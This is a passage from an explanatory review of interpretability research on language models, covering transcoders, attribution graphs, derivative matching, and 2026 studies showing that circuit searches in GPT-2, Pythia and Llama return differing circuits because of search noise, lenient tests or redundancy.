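Testing the map on new cases depends less on assumptions about how networks store information. If a model tracks which name a sentence repeats, a map that finds this information should work for any names. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned something about the particular names. The same kind of map had passed an ordinary test on new sentences with familiar names, so researchers need to choose test cases that differ from the training cases in ways that should not matter under the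 proposed algorithm.

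## Substitute components that match a layer's output

Researchers who study language models often replace a layer with a more readable component trained to give nearly the same output. They do this because the layer's own units are hard to interpret, as one unit often responds to several unrelated subjects. This substitution is the closest counterpart in interpretability to replacing a magnet's interior with an equivalent surface layer. The risk is that the new component produces the output by a different method than the original layer.

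### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier rewrite a layer's activations, h, using a few features from a long list. Each feature has a fixed vector, which the autoencoder multiplies by the feature's activation. The results add up to an approximation of h, written ĥ, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for active features)

where α sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. In a common alternative, called TopK, the autoencoder keeps only the k largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero.

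When descriptions are equally accurate, the penalty can determine which one training favours. Suppose a layer has two units, both with an activation of 2, and the autoencoder's features have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The autoencoder can reproduce the layer's activations by activating the first two features at 2 each, or the third alone at 2.83. If the penalty is the sum of the feature activations, it is 4 for the pair and 2.83 for the single feature, so training favours the single feature.

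A transcoder has the same structure, but it reads a layer's input and predicts the layer's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through the MLPs of language models and found them at least as sparse and as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

Olah (2025) argues in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, that researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder describes activations that the network has already computed, while a transcoder computes the layer's output itself. A transcoder can therefore be accurate and readable but work differently from the layer, and it might then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

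### Replacement models and attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for tracing circuits, which replaces every MLP in a language model at once with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The resulting model is called a replacement model.

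For an 18-layer research model, the largest cross-layer transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active at each token (a word or piece of a word). The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those the original answered wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match, but for a different small model and different prompts, so the figures aren't comparable. That paper found no circuit for one task in the model, and it infers from the high match that a poor replacement cannot be the reason. But the match measures behaviour, so the replacement could still be missing a mechanism.

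To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add it to the transcoder's output as a constant. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between words. The local model's output on that prompt is identical to the original's only because of these corrections.

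The researchers draw the local model's computation as an attribution graph. Its nodes include the words of the prompt, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. The strength of the connection from feature s to feature t is

A = aₛw

where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the weight of the path from s to t. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's input is simply the sum of its incoming connections. The full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove those with little influence on the output.

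For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several parallel pathways. One combines the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. Others estimate the size of the sum, and all the pathways together lead to 95.

### A transcoder that memorises

Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can learn the wrong method. The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two ReLU units per number, as in the pizza algorithm.

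Most of the training inputs are random, but one input, p, appears repeatedly. Its first three numbers are 1 and the rest are 0. The original layer does not treat p differently from any other input. The transcoder, however, can learn a "datapoint feature" for it, with the output

p × max(0, λ(p·x) − b)

where p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in the input x.

With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation on p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it correctly outputs p. The transcoder uses only this one feature, whereas the original method uses three, one for each number. If p makes up 5% of the training data, as in one of Olah's experiments, the shortcut reduces the number of active features by two on one input in 20, or by 0.1 per input on average. This advantage grows with more repetition or a heavier sparsity penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two determined whether datapoint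 features formed.

To benefit from the shortcut, the transcoder has to keep the three ordinary features off when the input is p, and in the experiment it adjusted their weights to do so. If they also stay off very close to p, a small change to the input reveals the difference:

| First three inputs | Original layer | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

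In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input. In the transcoder, lowering one input lowers all three outputs.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

Olah therefore proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives, which measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The full table of derivatives is called the Jacobian. At p, the Jacobians for the first three numbers are:

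| | Original layer | Datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| First output | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second output | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third output | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Derivative matching adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared differences, which is 6 here. No values of λ and b make this penalty zero, because a single feature always moves the three outputs together. Large models have too many derivatives to compare one by one, so the training procedure makes small changes to the input in random directions and compares how the outputs of the layer and its substitute respond.

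In the toy model this removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted. Derivatives help because they depend on the layer's behaviour at nearby inputs, which the training data may not include. They also reflect the weights, but do not change under the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units.

Olah calls the results very preliminary and doubts that matching derivatives perfectly is desirable in a real model. Language models probably represent more features than they have units, so each feature shares units with others. This sharing adds small derivatives that have little to do with the feature itself, and an exact match would copy those too. A transcoder might also satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active.

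### Known units and skipped steps

In most language models nobody knows the right features, so researchers cannot check whether a transcoder has found them. To avoid this problem, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 units, but only eight can be active at a time. The units themselves are therefore sparse features, and most of those the researchers examined had a clear meaning.

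They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on one layer, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. For every real unit, they looked for the learned feature whose output vector pointed in the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones).

| | Error in the layer's output | Average similarity to the real units |
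|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.8% | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 1.0% | 0.709 |

The transcoder did better on both measures. But a similarity of 0.709 means an angle of about 45°, a large discrepancy for a component that reproduces the output with an error of only 1%.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. Suppose one layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the next layer computes whether both are true. Only four of the 16 possible inputs make both true. A cross-layer transcoder can learn a feature for each of the four and write the answer directly into the later layer's output, so its graph shows one step where the network takes two.

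The sparsity penalty in *Circuit Tracing* is low for such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all a feature's output vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers doubles that length, so the penalty is at most twice that for writing to one layer. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of shortcut in a small logic network with a known mechanism. It also gives preliminary evidence from language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

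Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On a prompt about capital cities, their single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version reduced this to a much shorter path. The shorter path makes the graph easier to read, but it misdescribes the original model if that model does pass information back and forth between these features.

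### Testing the graphs on the original model

To check an attribution graph, the researchers change features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. In the addition example, they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. This disrupted the final-digit pathway but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, as the graph predicts. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning would suggest.

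In broader tests across 20 prompts, they switched off every feature in each graph in turn and measured the effect on later features. The graph's ranking of these effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

A stricter test made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared how their internal activations shifted. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders did not solve the problem, and were even worse at predicting the size of the later changes.

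Some of the successes were almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C. The researchers calculate the connection from A to B using the original model's attention patterns and keep those patterns fixed during the test, so suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B. The informative result is the effect on C. In the case studies, they usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, and such a strong push might act through a normally inactive pathway.

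Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, where option B is 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the text of option B, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Further experiments suggested that attention accounts for much of that recognition.

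### Different features from the same data

Another way to test a list of features is to train the autoencoder again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model and the training data the same and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. Any differences between the resulting lists are therefore differences in the explanation, not in the network being explained.

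They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if the features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both in the weights that read the layer and in the weights that reconstruct it. For a small model, Pythia 160M, the two autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of about 131,000. Even with nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

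Some of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other autoencoder had no similar feature. Larger autoencoders had less overlap in their features, so increasing their size does not lead to one complete list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of everything the model uses.

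Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and compared features only by their reconstruction vectors. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing some of the stable features harmed the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

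The unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. Different sets of axes can describe the same space, just as positions on a map can be given along axes running north and east or north-east and north-west. To test whether this could cause the instability, the researchers created artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. Some of the disagreement between autoencoders may therefore be a choice of axes, though the experiment does not show that all of it is.

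Researchers can also make the features more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, built a new autoencoder from the most stable ones and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder of the same size. Penalising the sum of the feature activations instead of using TopK nearly eliminated unstable features, but at similar sparsity the autoencoder explained 83% of the variation in the activations it reconstructed, instead of 89%. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

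Stable features were much rarer when the researchers repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though automatic descriptions of its features could still score well. Stability is therefore a useful check, but it does not show that a feature is part of the layer's mechanism. Training on Olah's repeated input favours a datapoint feature in every transcoder, so the same mistaken feature could appear in all of them.

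### Features that copy single units

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) checked both stability and derivatives. They examined 13 published transcoders and found many features whose weights closely matched those of a single unit in the original MLP. In late layers, these "neuron features" often accounted for more than half of all feature activations.

The researchers compared Jacobians by cosine similarity. Olah's datapoint feature would score 0.58 on this measure for the three numbers above. In the Gemma 3 4B language model, a transcoder scored only about 0.3 against the real layer. Its neuron features alone scored about the same, while the other features scored about 0.05 by themselves. When the researchers changed the random seed, a large share of the features that recurred were neuron features, from 7,600 of 9,800 in a small transcoder to 10,500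 of 22,000 in one with a million features.

Starting the transcoder's weights from those of the real units preserves this correspondence. The share of features whose input weights resembled a real unit's rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same accuracy sooner. But this method builds in the assumption that the layer's own parts are the right ones.

A layer's original units can also serve as its substitute. Ameisen and colleagues found that keeping only the most active units worked worse than a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same until they added a trained linear correction to the output. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original's than with a transcoder, even though the units reproduced the layer's output less accurately. A transcoder can thus gain accuracy on parts of the output that hardly affect the model's predictions.

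Transcoders still pick out some patterns that single units miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features specific to 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 76% of the time, while single units almost never did. They are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. They also tested derivatives rather than interventions, so a feature that contributes little to the Jacobian match might still predict what happens when someone changes the network.

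## Whether language models have one circuit for a task

The ambiguity appears in trained language models as well as in toy networks like the one with 85 perfect circuits for XOR, which had only a handful of units. Three studies from 2026 each found different circuits, or different groups of units, that did the same job in a trained language model. There are at least three possible reasons. The model may contain several mechanisms for the task. The search may be noisy and return a different part of one mechanism each time. Or the test may be so lenient that it accepts circuits the model doesn't use.

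### How researchers find a circuit

The standard example is the name-completion task from earlier sections ("After Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to"), which researchers call indirect-object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this and described a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that Tom's name has occurred before. Others use this signal to make later heads, called name movers, attend less to Tom. The name movers then copy Ann's name to the output.

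Researchers test a circuit by ablating the rest of the model, which means replacing its activations with values that carry no information about the answer. Zero ablation sets each activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling replaces it with its value on a single different input, as in an interchange intervention.

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters because later units may rely on a nearly constant value. Suppose a head's activation is always close to 10, and a later unit subtracts 10 from it. Zero ablation puts the later unit at −10, a value it never normally takes, even though the head carried no information about the sentence. Mean ablation leaves the later unit near 0, where it usually is. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results and used mean activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

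Newer methods automatically select individual connections instead of whole heads. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 connections that carry one component's output to a later component. A method called ACDC works backwards from the model's output and drops each connection whose ablation changes that output by less than a set threshold. Faster methods estimate these effects from gradients, and others train an on–off switch for every connection.

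Researchers already had reason to distrust these circuits' scores. Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness score can change with the type of ablation, and that a circuit with a good average score can still fail on individual inputs.

### Two circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for circuits that differed as much as possible. They trained on–off switches for the connections of GPT-2 small, with penalties for errors, for using many connections, and for leaving out connections that could still do the task by themselves. After finding one circuit, they added a fourth penalty for reusing its connections:

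overlap penalty = (1/N) × Σ pₑ

Here N is the total number of connections, pₑ is roughly the probability that the switch for connection e is on, and the sum covers the connections in the earlier circuit. For the name-completion task they obtained this pair:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with everything else set to zero | 100% | 100% |
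| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 connections that appear in either, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tests of grammar and code completion, the overlap within each pair was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

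The circuits differ even without the penalty, though the penalty exaggerates the differences. On the name-completion task, two runs without it, from different random starting points, produced circuits that overlapped by 18.5%. In 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit.

These circuits differ mainly in their wiring. A and B share 64% of their heads and MLPs, but each uses about 70% of all the components, so a large overlap is almost unavoidable.

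The accuracy test is lenient because a circuit passes if it gives the right name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. Guessing scores 50%, and a circuit can score 100% while giving both names very low probabilities. Chen and colleagues also tried another search method with two training targets. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 6.4% when the target was only to choose between the candidate answers, and 34% when it was to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. They think the stricter target forces circuits to keep connections that have little to do with the task. Even so, a large part of the variety depended on how much of the output a circuit had to reproduce.

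Chen and colleagues argue that A and B are both active whenever the model runs, unlike the backup heads that Wang and colleagues discovered, which copy the name only after an experimenter ablates the main name movers. But removing A leaves the model guessing, although 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections are still in place, which suggests that A and B aren't independent routes. This isn't a clean test, because removing A also removes the 96 connections it shares with B, and the search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task. It does mean that two circuits can each work alone without being backups for each other in the complete model.

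### A circuit with three connections

On their own, the 11 connections common to all 20 circuits still choose the right name more than 90% of the time. By searching among them, Chen and colleagues reduced the name-completion circuit to three connections. One runs from the input to the first MLP, the next from that MLP to a head in layer 10, and the last from the head to the output. With everything else set to zero, this circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. Removing its connections from the full model had these effects:

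| Connections removed | Accuracy of the full model |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single connection is indispensable, but a model that loses two usually prefers the wrong name. This is worse than losing all information about the names, which would give 50% accuracy.

When the researchers banned all three connections from the search, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They found one only after splitting the sentences by whether the repeated name comes first or second, and concluded that even the three connections together are not essential. The split weakens this evidence, because the answer is always in the same place within each group, so a circuit could succeed by always choosing the first name, or always the second, without detecting the repetition.

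The head in layer 10 is also surprising. It appears to be one that Wang and colleagues called a negative name mover, because in the full model it lowers the scores of the names it attends to and so makes the right answer less likely. Its remaining connections suggest how it could produce the right answer alone. A head uses some of its inputs to set how much weight each word gets, and another to determine what it outputs. The three-connection circuit keeps only the second kind, so the head should weight all the words equally. Tom's name would then count twice and Ann's once, so the head would lower Tom's score more, leaving Ann's name with the higher score.

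If this is right, the small circuit solves the task by counting names, whereas the name movers in the full model find the correct name and copy it. Either method would pass a test that only compares two names.

### Why a search should find many circuits

Chen and colleagues explain the variety with a counting argument, which they call the distributive dense circuit hypothesis. They assume that each connection adds a roughly fixed amount to an answer's score. Suppose there are 20 connections, each adding a whole number from 0 to 100, and any ten of them form a circuit. There are 184,756 possible circuits but only 1,001 possible totals, so many circuits must have the same total. In a language model the totals need only be close, because a small error does not change which answer scores highest. Chen and colleagues prove that if there are enough circuits relative to the number of distinguishable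 outcomes, some pairs of circuits with matching outcomes will share few connections.

The argument weakens as the test gets more demanding. With two test sentences, each circuit in the example has two totals, and there are about a million possible pairs of totals, so two circuits are not guaranteed to match. The number of outcomes in the theorem likewise grows exponentially with the number of inputs and scores. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and it is a separate assumption that they agree with the full model.

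This argument gives a reason to expect many circuits in any large network to pass a limited test, whether or not the model uses them as separate routes. It therefore supports the explanation that the test is lenient at least as well as the explanation that the model has redundant circuits.

### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. In their task, a prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The rule doesn't depend on which words are used, so the researchers could vary word frequency without changing the task.

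They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the models' training text. Each band had 703 lower-case words, with the same mix of word lengths. For a fifth condition, they drew words from all the bands, choosing common words more often. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, those for rare words were consistently bigger, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. To find out whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others:

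| Model size (parameters) | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on other conditions, relative to own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% | 81% |
| 160 million | 58.9% | 55.7% | 93% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 47.8% | 46.5% | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% | 97% |

In the largest model, the supposedly specialised connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own condition and by 73 on the others, so they were hardly specialised.

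Most of the structural variation also appeared when the frequency band stayed the same. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the connections recurred in all three runs on the same band, yet a circuit from one run worked equally well on the words from another. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed almost as well as a complete circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore infer that there is one mechanism and that ACDC picks different connections from it. They also replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from a second prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, such as the 23rd of 24 in one model. By then the model may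 already have found the target, so the result shows that the model represents the answer similarly across bands but reveals less about how it finds the answer.

Their check on the method is more convincing. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first word. In six networks, a separate ablation test confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

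Smaller differences might go unnoticed. ACDC kept or removed each connection for all word positions at once, so it could not show whether two bands used the same connection at different positions. The circuits were also not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well, but rare-word circuits were no longer consistently larger, and the imbalance reversed in four of the five models.

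Chen and colleagues' circuits had much less in common. The first five they found with the overlap penalty shared 41 connections, about 4% of an average circuit, whereas in the Pythia models between 27% and 74% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions. The difference may come from the test, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used resampling and their search compared probabilities for every possible next word. But they also did not penalise overlap, and the tasks and models were different, so we cannot attribute the difference to any one of these choices.

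They also measured how much a common testing shortcut can inflate a circuit's measured accuracy. Many researchers keep every connection that leaves a chosen component, including those the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this shortcut raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

### How much of the variation is noise

A noisy search would return different circuits even if the model had only one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced this noise from single connections to whole circuits. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of ablating each connection for each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect, so a connection that matters a lot for one sentence may matter little for another. When they used a fast gradient-based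 estimate instead, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

The researchers then made 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. Pairs of these circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. The overlap was about 80% with newly generated examples or reworded prompts.

Changing the settings of the search could have larger effects. On the name-completion task in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, two variants of the method produced circuits that overlapped by only 7%. But the seven circuits in this comparison had between 3 and 12 connections, and each differed from the model on at least 69% of inputs. Since none of them explained the model well, their variety is weak evidence about whether a model has several good explanations.

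Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from non-identifiability. Circuits that vary because the data are limited should converge as more data are added, but if several circuits truly fit the evidence, more data will not remove the differences. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 80% across at least 100 resampled datasets. Even the most repeatable Pythia circuits overlapped by 79.5% across three fresh datasets, just below this threshold.

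Chen and colleagues' results include a purer example of search noise. They ran ACDC on the same task with the same threshold and changed only the order in which it examined the heads within a layer. This order has no meaning for the model, but the circuits changed:

| | Resampling | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of connections | 353 | 2,195 |
| Connections found in every run | 174 | 302 |
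| Connections found in at least one run | 608 | 6,951 |

The connections found in every run make up 29% of the total under resampling and 4% under zero ablation. The type of ablation therefore affects both the size of a circuit and how unique it appears.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reduced the search by choosing 12 neurons (individual MLP units) and testing all 4,096 subsets of them. One test question was who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, but to reach it the model has to identify the main character, Simba. When Yavuz copied in the neurons' activations from a simpler question whose answer is Simba, the model answered "Simba" to the original question.

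Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this intervention made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

These alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's logit (the model's raw score) minus the intermediate answer's. When this difference was below 4, separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 when it was larger. Yavuz calls the finding exploratory because the cut-off was chosen after some of the results were available and confidence varied with the question.

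The same pattern could arise if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 1. If the lead is 3, any four neurons reverse it, and the 12 can be split into three separate groups of four. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four. Only the first case seems to offer alternatives, even though the neurons do the same thing in both. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects did roughly add up, so separate subsets may be parts of one combined signal rather than different mechanisms.

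In another experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave opposite verdicts on the same neurons. A smaller model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal had a large effect:

| Intervention | Reduction in the right answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Set the 12 neurons to zero | 27% |
| Give them their values from other capital questions | About 0 |
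| Set 12 random neurons to zero | About 0 |

The activations of the selected neurons had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal, whereas resampling replaced it with almost the same value. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular capital. Comparing them with random neurons, the usual control, would not have revealed this.

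### How to tell the three explanations apart

Search noise is the explanation with the most direct support, since the order in which ACDC examines heads cannot change the model's mechanism. Lenient testing also has good support, because a stricter target made Chen and colleagues' circuits much more alike. The evidence for real redundancy is weaker. The backup heads show that GPT-2 small has some spare capacity, but nobody has shown that two whole circuits work side by side. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are compatible with such redundancy, but that only targeted ablation of several circuits could establish it.

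To run such an experiment, researchers would first repeat the search with more data. If the circuits converge, the differences were noise. They would then keep only circuits that match the model's full output on new inputs, and choose two, A and B, with no connections in common. Finally, they would remove each circuit from the otherwise intact model by resampling, and then remove both:

| What the model contains | Without A | Without B | Without both |
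|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate routes, A and B | Works | Works | Fails |
| One mechanism that needs parts of both | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A and B can do the task, but the model uses neither | Works | Works | Works |

Backup heads make the first row harder to interpret. If the model still works without A, B may have been contributing all along, or it may have taken over only after A was removed. The researchers would therefore also have to measure how much each circuit adds to the right answer's score before removing anything, because a backup adds little while the main circuit is working.
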